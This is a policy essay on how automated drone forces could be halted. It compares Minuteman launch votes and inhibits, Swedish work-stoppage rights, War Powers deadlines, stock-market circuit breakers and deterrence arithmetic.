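An enemy would need the help of four officers either to launch missiles without an order or to block a rightful launch. The first would take both officers in two crews, and the second would take one officer in each of four crews. By this count the design guards equally against both, though the count leaves out the airborne post and assumes that a single vote can never launch a missile.

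### What happens after a single vote

Public sources disagree on whether one crew can launch alone. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an Air Force officer told Wiese. But in 1961 the design let a single surviving crew launch the squadron's missiles after a six-hour delay, in case an attack had destroyed the other launch centres. If an attack had an even chance of destroying each of the five centres, there would be a 16% chance that exactly one survived.

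Blair, the former launch officer, described a much shorter wait of about 30 minutes in his 2010 Time article, *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* He said the delay would give crews a chance to cancel an illicit command before the missiles accepted it. He appears to be the only public source for that figure, and parts of the 1961 description remain secret.

| Votes to launch | No crew inhibits | One crew inhibits |
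|---|---|---|
| One | No launch, according to Wiese's officer; launch after about 30 minutes, according to Blair; launch after six hours in the 1961 design | The missiles hold |
| Two or more | The missiles launch | The missiles launch |

If Blair was right, a launch command eventually takes effect if the other crews don't respond, so two rogue officers with the right codes could launch the squadron's missiles unless someone noticed and sent an inhibit command in time.

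### The Fletcher committee

The inhibit command was part of the design before the first Minuteman went on duty. In July 1961, after a memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher to examine the missile's safety. The committee warned in its September report, Air Force Systems Command's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), that existing safety rules mostly governed people, whereas Minuteman had replaced many of those people with a machine.

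An appendix drawn from a study by John Bower of RAND, a research organisation, explains why the override existed. The two officers in one centre might send a launch command through error, confusion or disloyalty, so other crews needed a way to suspend it. But an enemy agent could use the same power to impede a rightful launch. The designers therefore made a second crew's launch command start the countdown regardless of any inhibit.

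The committee found that this kind of halt left the missiles in a dangerous state. After one vote and one inhibit, the first vote still counted, so a single vote from a different crew would launch the missiles. They stayed in this state until somebody visited every silo to reset them. Meanwhile, the other crews would be expecting a launch order, and the committee thought they would be "quite trigger happy". One deranged crew could then launch the whole squadron. The committee wanted the missiles to reset themselves after a short delay, with safeguards to prevent one officer from inhibiting a launch permanently.

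Bower proposed abolishing the inhibit, which would have left a traitor with no stop command to misuse. Instead, a single launch vote would expire after about five minutes unless a second crew joined it. That rule alone would have prevented a lone surviving crew from launching, so he added an electronic roll call that would let one crew launch if no other centre answered. The Air Force evidently kept the inhibit, since the panel from about 1968 had a switch for it.

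A drone force could have the same fault the committee found. If a pause left the attack order stored in the drones, and one hasty officer could reactivate it, the force might be more dangerous during the pause than before the attack.

The committee also doubted that officers would go wrong independently. It pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police tended to come in spurts. It recommended a wall between the two officers in each centre during a launch, so that neither could coerce the other.

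### When the crews fall silent

Fletcher's engineers also had to decide what a missile should do if it lost contact with its crew. They proposed that each launch centre send its ten missiles a continuous tone that would prevent them from launching. If an explosion cut the cable, the tone would stop and the missile would become ready to accept votes. Having a cut cable disable the missile sounded safer, but the engineers rejected this because one explosion could then have disabled ten missiles. The University of Arkansas Press appendix describes a similar tone on the first Minutemen.

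In the present force, an airborne command post can also launch the missiles by radio if their crews fall silent. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the missiles would not launch automatically if their crews died, correcting some accounts that suggested they would. Crews must send the missiles a "stand-down" message every six hours, and another launch centre can answer for a silent one. If nobody responds within ten minutes of the prompt, the missiles begin to accept commands from the aircraft, but they stay in their silos until they receive a valid launch command.

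Drone designers could borrow this idea. A drone that lost contact with its headquarters could start accepting orders from a second one, instead of carrying on blindly or stopping. An enemy would then have to jam its links to both headquarters to halt it, although someone trying to send it false orders would have a second channel to attack.

The airborne post also weakens any collective refusal by the crews. An Air Force officer told Wiese that the aircraft could launch the missiles even if an enemy had compromised every crew in the complex. Public accounts don't explain how this would work if the crews were alive and kept sending the routine message. The Air Force tests the airborne system every year, but its performance data are classified, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

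### The outage of October 2010

On 23 October 2010, a squadron of 50 missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with its launch crews for about 45 minutes. The five launch centres share a network and take turns transmitting, each in its own time slot. An Air Force spokesman said that one centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).

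The Air Force's main reassurance was that it could still have fired the missiles. Its officials found no sign of malicious interference and said backup systems had kept working and the airborne post could have taken over. One official called the outage "not insignificant" but "not catastrophic", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

Blair was more worried about an unauthorized launch, which he argued the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel. If a rogue crew had sent a launch command moments before the blackout, the missiles would have accepted it after about 30 minutes, about 15 minutes before contact returned. The only other way to stop them was for security teams to visit each silo and insert safety pins. But the silos are at least three miles apart, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), and Cronk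 reported that it took several hours just to inspect them all.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions, but they may also have disagreed about the facts. A news report reposted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Air Force Lost Some Communication with Nuclear Missiles* (2010) cites officials who said the Air Force could monitor and communicate with the missiles throughout. If they meant that the underground crews could do so, Blair was wrong. However, Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a journalist whose sources said the crews had lost contact and only an aircraft could have controlled the missiles. That fits Blair's account better, and the officials may have been counting the aircraft.

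Even Blair acknowledged that an unauthorised launch was a remote possibility. A rogue crew would also have needed an unlock code. Blair (2015) wrote that crews had set the unlocking panel to eight zeros until 1977, so they could have launched without outside help. Since then, crews have received the code only as part of a launch order. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used the eight zeros. But Blair quoted the Air Force's own declassified history, which says that the service removed the code from the launch centres so that one officer could sleep during a shift.

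On Blair's account, the outage was a shared failure like those in the reactor study, because it simultaneously left every crew unable to cancel a rogue vote. Officials authorized to stop a drone force would therefore need at least one channel that doesn't depend on the main network.

### What the design assumes

Under the Minuteman rule, one crew can delay a launch, but several can overrule the delay. A drone force could copy this by letting any one officer pause an attack and any two others resume it. But a Minuteman crew can stop a missile only before launch, because it can't be recalled and has no self-destruct mechanism. The drone officer would be interrupting an attack that had already begun.

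The rule suits the Minuteman force partly because its crews only have to decide whether an order is authentic. Each crew can check this for itself, and if the order is authentic, every loyal crew should reach the same answer. A lone crew that disagrees is probably mistaken or disloyal. The officer who sees the drones burning fuel trucks, however, has to judge whether a genuine order has led to a mistake, and may be the only person with the evidence. Two colleagues who hadn't watched the video might override the officer simply because the minister's order was authentic. To prevent this, the state could require them to watch the same video before voting to resume.

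The override also depends on having few crews. Suppose that any two officials can cancel a colleague's pause, and that each has a 5% chance of wanting to cancel a justified one. If four others have the power, at least two of them will want to cancel a justified pause 1.4% of the time. With 19 others, the figure is 25%, and with 99 it is 96%. A state with many such officials would have to require more votes for an override or let only a few of them vote.

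Minuteman crews also have no say in whether a presidential order is wise, so two obedient crews could override one that inhibited an authentic launch because it thought the war was madness. According to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability programme tries to remove people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys if the president ordered it. A state that wanted its officers to stop drones from carrying out a genuine but mistaken order would need some of the people this programme is meant to exclude.

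## Halts that lapse unless a higher authority confirms them

Under ratification, one official's halt lapses after a set time, say 15 minutes, unless a higher authority confirms it. An officer who sees fuel trucks burning can stop the attack without permission, but a bribed officer can't keep the force idle for long. In the Minuteman force, by contrast, a halt stands unless other crews act to cancel it.

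The time limit has to be long enough for somebody to check the officer's claim and short enough to spoil an enemy's plans. The designers also have to choose who can confirm a halt. The commander who ordered the attack is the quickest to reach but may be the least willing to admit the attack was a mistake. The designers must also decide whether officials may halt the same attack twice, and who takes over if the confirming authority is dead or out of reach.

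The most important choice is whether the pause continues or the attack resumes when the ratifier doesn't answer. If the pause continues, an enemy who wants the drones idle has a reason to kill the ratifier or jam the line. If the attack resumes, a leader who is misusing the force could put the ratifier on a long flight and wait for every halt to lapse.

### Sweden's safety representatives

Swedish law lets a single safety representative suspend work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health, and gives an outside body the power to review the suspension. Workplaces with five or more employees have safety representatives, whom the local union almost always appoints.

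The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes the procedure. The representative tells the employer that the work must stop and records the reasons in writing. If the employer agrees that the work is dangerous, it fixes the problem, and work resumes once the representative accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority then either prohibits the work or lets the employer resume it immediately. Either side can appeal to a court within three weeks.

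Under the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977), ordinary workers have a narrower right than representatives, who can stop everyone else's work too. A worker who discovers such a danger must report it, and doesn't have to pay for losses caused by not working while waiting for instructions to resume.

When a Swedish safety representative stops dangerous work, the stop lasts until the Work Environment Authority rules on it. Delay hurts the employer, who therefore has good reason to call the authority quickly. If a military halt lapsed after 15 minutes unless a higher authority confirmed it, the pressure to act quickly would fall on the officer who wants the attack to stay stopped.

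The law also protects representatives who are wrong. *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form from the union Pappers, quotes the clause that frees them from liability for any damage a stop causes. According to LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, they aren't liable for failing to stop dangerous work either, because the law gives them a right, not a duty, to stop it. An armed force with the same rule couldn't hold a junior officer liable for failing to stop an attack that a minister had approved.

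Arbetsmiljöverket, to use the authority's Swedish name, publishes the number of stops that employers ask it to review:

| Year | Contested stops | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

The most common reasons for stops in 2025 were threats and violence, and the indoor environment. In many cases the authority gets the two sides to agree on a solution, so it doesn't have to rule. Its annual report gives the number of cases and inspections but not the share of stops the authority upheld. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because employers contest only the stops they disagree with and may settle first if they know they will lose.

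Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's 2024 report on recruiting more of them, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud*. In 2025 there was therefore about one contested stop for every 860 representatives. At that rate, a representative makes a contested stop, rightly or wrongly, about once in 310,000 days, whereas each of the 20 officials in the earlier example wrongly halted the force about once in 1,000 days.

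So people who can stop work alone, without liability, don't necessarily do it all the time. But nobody counts the uncontested stops. Most representatives also probably face a serious and immediate danger very rarely, whereas an officer watching an air campaign might have doubts every day. Some representatives may also be too reluctant to stop work. In focus groups for the recruitment report, union participants said people avoid the role partly because they fear falling out with their boss and colleagues.

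### What happens to the right in the Swedish armed forces

Sweden's Work Environment Act lets the government make special rules for "total defence", meaning military and civil defence together. According to a commentary in Legislationline's *Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), which covers amendments up to 2005, the Act normally applies to the armed forces in peacetime. The only exceptions the commentary mentions concern safety representatives' right to interrupt military exercises.

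The Swedish armed forces' manual, *Handbok Systematiskt arbetsmiljöarbete* (2025), treats even combat in defence of Sweden as work that an employee does for an employer. The Act therefore still applies if Sweden is at war on its own territory, although the needs of total defence then override part of it. For military operations abroad, the manual reproduces a list of the provisions that apply, which includes most of the chapter on safety representatives but omits the section that lets them suspend work.

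Sweden thus lets one representative close a factory or a school, but does not let one halt the military operations abroad that most resemble a drone attack. Lawmakers may have thought it absurd to wait a day for an inspector in a firefight. That would be an objection to the slow review more than to the halt. In any case, the right protects the people doing the work, as do the rules on carrier decks and firing ranges, and the drivers of the fuel trucks would have no representative.

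### What silence means elsewhere

Other institutions have chosen different defaults:

| Arrangement | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish suspension of work | None | Work stays stopped |
| Toyota's cord | Until the car reaches the end of the work station | The line stops |
| American temporary restraining order | Usually 14 days | The restrained party may go ahead |
| War Powers Resolution | 60 days, plus up to 30 for withdrawal | The president must end the operation |

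On Toyota's assembly lines, a team leader can prevent a halt before it takes effect. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a signal and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work station, often about a minute later, and stops there unless the team leader has cleared the problem.

A drone force could copy this by giving a second officer two minutes to look at the video before a colleague's halt takes effect. That would prevent many false halts, and a second officer who was loyal and quick could cancel a traitor's halt. But Toyota can let the line run for another minute because workers can repair a badly fitted door later, whereas drones that are burning fuel trucks would kill more drivers during the delay.

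American federal courts come closest to the proposal. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. The person who requests the order normally has to post security to compensate the other side if the order was wrongly issued. This discourages frivolous requests, but a junior officer could not post enough security to cover a lost battle. The person requesting the order also can't stop the other side without a judge's agreement.

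### The War Powers clock

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, puts the time limit on the use of force instead of on the halt. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days of when that report was due, unless Congress approves it. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely. The 60-day deadline doesn't apply if an armed attack on the United States has left Congress physically unable to meet.

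Congress authorised marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months in 1983, but later presidents have continued operations past the deadline without clear approval. During the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, a House vote to authorise the air war tied, and the bombing continued past the sixtieth day. The Clinton administration argued that Congress had approved the war by funding it, although under the resolution funding counts as approval only if the law specifically says so. In 2011 President Obama continued operations in Libya past the deadline. His administration argued that they weren't "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk and weren't in sustained fighting.

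That argument suits automated forces well. In September 2025 the American military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America. As the 60 days ran out, the Trump administration argued that the limit didn't apply, because drones were carrying out most of the strikes and the people on the boats couldn't endanger Americans. If other presidents accept this reasoning, the 60-day period may never begin for a force without soldiers.

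The 2026 war with Iran raised the question of whether a ceasefire stops the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February, and in March both houses of Congress voted down resolutions to end American involvement. A ceasefire began in April. When the 60 days ran out on 1 May, Congress still had not authorised the war. President Trump told Congress that the hostilities had terminated, so he needed no approval, although American ships were still blockading Iranian ports.

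No court has ever ordered a president to end an operation because the 60 days had passed. A timer in a drone's software would enforce the deadline automatically, but somebody would still have to define when it starts. A commander who disliked a halt might claim that it began ten minutes earlier, when the officer first voiced a doubt, leaving only five minutes to ratify it.

### Fifteen minutes against forty

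Suppose again that an enemy's missile launchers need 40 minutes to leave their shelters, fire and drive away, and that the drones would destroy them if allowed to hunt during that time. A bribed official can halt the drones for 15 minutes. When the halt lapses, the launchers still need 25 minutes, so the drones have a good chance of catching them in the open.

Three colluding officials can keep the drones idle for 45 minutes by calling halts in turn, each as the last one expires, and the launchers get away. If each official can call one halt of L minutes, an enemy that needs the drones idle for T minutes has to recruit T/L officials, rounded up to a whole number. If the same official can call halts repeatedly, the enemy has to recruit only one.

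The main attraction of a lapsing halt is that one person can order a short halt, but a long one takes several people. An honest officer can still stop the attack alone for the first 15 minutes, but it would take three traitors to keep the force halted for longer. In the earlier example, a list of 20 officials had an 18% chance of containing at least one traitor but only a 0.1% chance of containing three.

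Shorter halts force the enemy to recruit more officials, but they also give the higher authority less time to confirm a halt. Suppose that checking an officer's claim takes ten minutes on average, and that an unfinished check is equally likely to finish in any given minute. A halt lasting L minutes then has about an e^(−L/10) chance of expiring before the check is finished.

| Length of each halt | Officials the enemy needs for 40 minutes | Justified halts that expire before the check is finished |
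|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 22% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 5% |
| 45 minutes | 1 | 1% |

With a 15-minute limit, more than one in five justified halts would lapse before anyone had established whether the vehicles were fuel trucks. Faster checking would help more than any change to the limit. If the average check took five minutes, only 5% would lapse early, and the enemy would still need three officials.

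A limit on repeats could defeat the three colluders. If nobody may halt the same attack again for two hours without the ratifier's consent, traitors can stop it for only 15 minutes in that time, however many of them there are. But the limit also binds honest officials. An officer who saw an ambulance drive up 20 minutes after the first halt would have no power to stop the attack. A leader who wanted to fire on his own people could have a follower call a needless halt at the start, and nobody else could then call one for two hours.

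A gentler limit would require more officials to sign each successive halt of an attack: one for the first, two for the second and three for the third, with nobody allowed to sign twice. An enemy would then need six traitors to halt the attack for 45 minutes, while two honest officials could still stop it for the ambulance.

None of these limits protects against an enemy that needs only ten minutes to attack. An enemy that knows how long a halt lasts will look for an attack it can complete in that time.

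### Restarting without a fresh decision

When a halt expires without confirmation, the drones start attacking again without anyone making a new decision. Supporters of automatic resumption reply that the people who approved the launch already made the decision and never withdrew their order. They argue that one officer's doubt shouldn't cancel that order just because a minister was slow to respond.

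But the approvers consented to an attack on missile launchers, and an officer has since reported that the drones are burning fuel trucks. If nobody answers the report, the drones automatically resume the attack as if it were false. Conditions may also have changed during the pause, as they can around a machine after an emergency stop. The pause might have used up the time the commander intended for the attack, and the Pentagon's directive would then require the weapon to stop or get further input.

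Responsibility for any drivers killed after the restart would also be hard to assign, because the approvers never heard the officer's objection and the ratifier never ruled on it. A lapsed court order doesn't create this problem, because when a judge's order against demolishing a house expires, the house stays up until somebody decides to send in the crew.

A drone force could work the same way. When the halt expired, the drones could accept orders again but would not attack until someone ordered them to. The officer could no longer keep them idle, and a named person would have to take responsibility for resuming.

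How much time is lost depends on who can give that order. In the example, the launchers still need 25 minutes when the halt expires. If one commander on duty can restart the attack in two minutes, the traitor has gained 17 minutes for the enemy, which isn't enough. If all the original approvers must agree again, collecting their answers could take longer than 25 minutes, and a single traitor would then achieve what otherwise takes three. Requiring a written decision, as the offshore rules do, would guard against a careless restart but add another minute or so.

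Jamming complicates the choice between drones that return to readiness when a halt lapses and drones that resume automatically. Suppose a bribed official halts the drones and the enemy then jams their communications. Drones that had returned to readiness could not receive the order to resume, so a 15-minute halt would last as long as the jamming. Drones that resumed automatically would go back to hunting launchers after 15 minutes. But if an honest officer had called the halt to stop them from burning fuel trucks, nobody could renew it during the jamming, and they would start burning trucks again.

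For an attack that the state chose to begin, returning to readiness seems the better default, provided that one commander can restart the drones quickly, because such an attack can usually wait a few minutes for somebody to answer the officer. Automatic resumption makes more sense during an invasion, when headquarters may have been destroyed and idle drones may help the enemy. Even then, the drones could resume against all targets except the vehicles the officer questioned.

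## Matching the authority to the size of the halt

A state can also reduce the harm from a false halt by limiting how much of the force one person can stop. Under this proposal, the more drones a halt would stop, the more people must agree to it, or the higher their rank must be. The officer who sees fuel trucks burning could act alone to stop the drones over that road, but would need colleagues to agree before stopping a whole region and senior officials to agree before stopping everything.

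The proposal assumes that F, the harm from a false halt, grows faster than the number of idle drones, because the rest of the force may be able to cover for a single group that stops.

### Aborts and red cards

In close air support, aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, so a mistake can kill the people the pilot is trying to help. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) reserves control of the final attack for certified controllers. A forward observer, who is trained to call for and adjust supporting fire, doesn't qualify. Stopping the attack apparently requires no certificate, since Lemoine (2016) writes in *What Close Air Support Is…And Isn't! (Part Two)* that "any player" can call an abort.

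That account comes from a practitioner, not from doctrine. The public can't check who may call an abort under the current American guide, ALSSA's *JFIRE* (2023), because its distribution is restricted. A revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3* added a discussion of aborts after launch, which some weapons don't allow.

An abort is a small halt, and the aircraft can often come round again within minutes.

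A "red card" stops more. When several countries fight an air war together, a central headquarters assigns targets to their aircraft, but each country can keep a team there with the power to hold its own aircraft back. According to Utrecht University's summary of a 2019 article by Jacobsen and Saugmann, the team asks whether its country is allowed to strike the target, wants to, and can do so with the weapons available. A red card can therefore block a strike even if it is legal.

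But a country's veto binds only its own forces. The headquarters can give the same target to another country's aircraft, so the people there may die anyway. An automated force could have the same problem if its software reassigns the work of drones that drop out. If the officer halted 50 drones attacking a group of trucks, the next group of drones would fly over and burn the remaining trucks. A small halt therefore has to cover the questioned targets as well as the drones attacking them.

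### How American stock markets do it

Stock markets have written down a whole system of halts of different sizes, including who or what can trigger each one.

The smallest halts affect a single share. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes rules under which computers block trades more than 5% away from a large company's recent share price, or 10% for most smaller ones, and a bigger move can lead to a five-minute pause. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, the exchange that lists a share can also call a regulatory halt in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days on its own authority (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026).

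When the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close, market-wide "circuit breakers" stop trading in all shares without requiring a human decision. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the present thresholds permanent.

People can also close the whole market, but the longest closure needs the president's acquiescence under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*. One person can close a single exchange. NYSE's *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* give that power to the chief executive or an officer the chief executive designates. The exchange's chair also had it until the SEC (2024) approved a change to the rules.

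| What stops | Who or what stops it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One share | Price limits, automatically | Five minutes |
| One share | The SEC | Up to ten business days |
| All shares | A 7% or 13% fall in the index, automatically | At least 15 minutes |
| All shares | A 20% fall in the index, automatically | The rest of the day |
| All trading on the New York exchange | Its chief executive or a designated officer | Up to about two days, unless the board approves more |
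| All trading nationwide | The SEC, if the president doesn't disapprove | Up to 90 days |

A rule can also let one senior person approve a halt in place of several junior ones. An old New York rule, reproduced in an SEC filing, required the approval of "a Floor Governor or two Floor Officials" for one kind of halt. An armed force could similarly accept one general or two colonels. This would save time when the general is available, but an enemy would then need to bribe only one person.

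The automatic trading halts replace human judgment with a numerical threshold, which has been hard to get right. In 1988 the lower threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, or about 12%. Share prices rose so much that regulators raised it to 350 points in 1997, yet that October a fall of only 4.5% was enough to stop trading. A rule that required extra signatures to halt "more than 100 drones" would likewise become stricter as the force grew.

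The market-wide halts also depend on one index. The exchanges' Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reported in 2021 that three data centres calculated the index, but that it had no completely independent backup and remained a "single point of failure". If drones stopped automatically when an estimate of civilian deaths passed some limit, an enemy could try to falsify the estimate instead of bribing anyone.

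### Whether an approaching halt makes people hurry

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it begins so they don't get stuck with falling shares. Their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived the effect from a mathematical model and looked for it in trading data. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the data covered S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices swung more and trading increased as the market approached a threshold. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that took effect when the market fell 5%. Falling prices triggered it on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed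 to volatility.

The American halts of March 2020 suggest that thresholds do not have a magnetic pull. The market hit the 7% threshold on four days. The Working Group noted that after reopening it fell to lows of between 8% and 12.2% without reaching 13%, and concluded that the thresholds had no such pull. This is weak evidence about the approach to 7%, however, because three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening. A more relevant study by WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, though exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. The SEC was more cautious. It found no apparent harm from the halts but no conclusive evidence that they had calmed anyone.

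The size of the halt may matter. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that limits on single shares had a cooling-off effect, the opposite of a magnet effect. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, in a small group of shares, the pull of such limits grew six-fold when the index came close to a market-wide halt. One possible reason is that a trader who can't sell one share can still sell others, while a market-wide halt prevents the trader from selling any.

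A commander who hears that senior officials are discussing a total halt might likewise order the drones to strike everything they can before it comes. The effect may be weaker among commanders than among thousands of competing traders, but it would take only one commander to order such an attack. The state could forbid new attacks while a vote is under way, but then whoever called the vote would halt the force before the vote was decided.

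### A thousand drones in twenty groups

Suppose a state has 1,000 drones in 20 groups of 50, with one operator for each group. Five groups make a region, and each of the four regions has four officers. An operator can halt their own group, any two of a region's officers can halt that region, and any three of seven senior officials can halt all the drones. The table shows how many drones traitors could stop, depending on their jobs.

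| Traitors | If all are operators | If all are officers in one region | If all are senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Three | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |

Three traitors with different jobs could stop at most 300 drones. To do so, two officers would halt their region, and an operator would halt a group elsewhere.

These limits depend on restricting each officer's authority to one region. If any two officers could halt any region, two traitors could halt all four in turn, and requiring three senior officials would not prevent it.

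Suppose again that each person independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor. There is an 18% chance that at least one operator is a traitor, as there was for the list of 20 officials, but that operator can now stop only 5% of the force. The chance that traitors can halt at least one region by themselves is about 0.24%, and the chance that three of the seven senior officials are traitors is about 0.003%.

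The effects of honest mistakes shrink in the same way. If each operator wrongly calls a halt about once in 1,000 days, there is a 45% chance of at least one false halt during a 30-day crisis, but each false halt would stop only one group. The chance that three senior officials with the same error rate all wrongly call a halt on the same day is about one in a million.

This protection also delays honest officials. Suppose a software update makes every drone mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers, and each of 20 drone groups burns one truck every ten minutes. A senior official who notices needs two colleagues to agree to a halt. If finding and convincing each one in turn takes ten minutes, the halt comes after 20 minutes and 40 trucks. A joint call might cut that to ten minutes and 20 trucks.

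The operator who first notices the problem can stop one group immediately but has to convince three senior officials to stop the rest. If each official takes ten minutes to convince, the other 19 groups would burn 57 more trucks in the meantime. Alerting the other operators would be much faster. If they could all check their screens and halt their own groups within three minutes, those groups would burn only about six more trucks.

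Even an agreed halt doesn't take effect everywhere at once. In March 2020 the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that arrived after the four halts had begun. If automated forces burn a truck after a halt has begun, the damage can't be reversed that way.

### When every group makes the same mistake

The proposal's main weakness is that it requires the most signatures when an error affects the most drones, as the software fault does. If F, the harm from a needless halt, is 1 and M, the harm from a missed halt, is 9, an official needs to be only 10% sure that a halt is needed to stop one group. When every group is burning fuel trucks, M is 20 times larger. If F is also 20 times larger for the whole force, 10% is still enough, so size alone doesn't justify demanding more certainty.

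The case for a higher threshold depends on F growing faster than M. If stopping everything would do 100 times as much harm as stopping one group, the threshold rises to 100 / (100 + 180), or 36%. A hundredfold difference may be realistic during an invasion, but probably not when the state is choosing when to attack and faces little danger from waiting.

An unlawful order is harder to stop than a software fault because the leader who gives it may have appointed the senior officials and needs only five of the seven to refuse a halt. The operators could still halt their own groups, but if six did so, the remaining 700 drones would carry out the order.

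A system built from small halts can miss a general problem. According to the MWCB Working Group, limits on single shares had paused only three S&P 500 companies before the first of the four market-wide halts of March 2020, none before the second or third, and one before the fourth. The exchanges detected the fall because they also measured the market as a whole. A drone force would similarly need somebody to compare what all the groups were hitting with what the approvers had authorised.

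### Letting small halts add up

One answer to common faults is to stop the whole force automatically when enough operators halt their own groups. Nobody then has to find a senior official. If each operator has a 30% chance of noticing the fault and they judge independently, the choice of number works out like this:

| Halted groups that stop the whole force | Force-wide faults stopped | Traitors needed to stop everything |
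|---|---|---|
| Three | 96% | Three operators |
| Five | 76% | Five operators |
| Eight | 23% | Eight operators |

With a threshold of three, three junior operators have as much power as three of the most senior officials. There are also more operators to bribe, which raises the chance of finding three traitors among them from 0.003% to about 0.1%.

An enemy could stop the entire force without traitors by driving ambulances past its launchers in three places, so that three honest operators rightly halt their own groups. Ordinary fighting could also stop the entire force. If each operator had a good local reason to call a halt one day in ten, three or more groups would halt on about a third of all days. The rule should therefore count only halts that happen close together and for the same reason, such as drones misidentifying the same kind of vehicle. Research on markets supports looking at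 the cause. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility had less of a magnet effect than one triggered by price, and Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working.

Several small halts could also trigger a short pause instead of a full stop. Three matching halts within ten minutes might pause every drone for five minutes and summon the seven senior officials. Three of them would have to agree to extend the pause. The exchanges did something similar in March 2020, when they opened a conference call before each halt and kept it open until trading resumed.

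The pause would also need a limit on repetition, or three operators could keep all 1,000 drones idle without any senior official's consent. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says that the 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC couldn't keep renewing its ten-day suspensions of trading in a single company's shares. The SEC's power had no explicit limit on renewals, and the commission had suspended trading in one company's shares back to back for more than a year, according to Justia's summary of the case.

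## Whether easy halts weaken deterrent threats

Whether a state's drone force deters its neighbours depends on what they expect it to do if they attack. If many officials can stop the response, a neighbour may expect that one of them will.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic reason to worry that easy halts weaken deterrent threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it, so an opponent may expect that person to back out. A threat is therefore stronger when backing out is difficult. In Schelling's example, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will probably win, because only the other driver can still swerve. Each official who can halt an automated force gives the state another way to back out of its threat.

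### Ten people who might stop the response

Suppose ten officials can each halt a justified response to an attack, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The response happens only if all ten refrain, and the chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Let G be what the enemy gains by attacking, H the harm that the response would do to it, and p the chance that the response happens. If the enemy keeps its gain either way, attacking is a bad bet when:

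p × H > G, which means H > G / p

| Who can halt the response | Chance that it happens | Punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 95% | 1.05 times the gain |
| Any one of ten | 60% | 1.7 times the gain |
| Any one of 20 | 36% | 2.8 times the gain |
| Any one of 50 | 8% | 13 times the gain |
| Any two of ten | 91% | 1.1 times the gain |

A nuclear response could do thousands of times more harm than a conquered province is worth, so on this arithmetic even an 8% chance of one should deter. Schelling likewise argued that a state can coerce an opponent with a "threat that leaves something to chance", as a climber might frighten a companion on the same rope by moving closer to the edge. A conventional drone force would do much less harm relative to the enemy's gain. If it could destroy only one and a half times that gain, ten independent halts would be enough to make the attack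 worthwhile.

Deterrence depends more on the enemy's estimate of the chance of a response than on the true chance. If the enemy thinks each of ten officials has an independent 10% chance of halting the response, it will expect a response only 35% of the time. If it has recruited one of those officials, it will expect no response.

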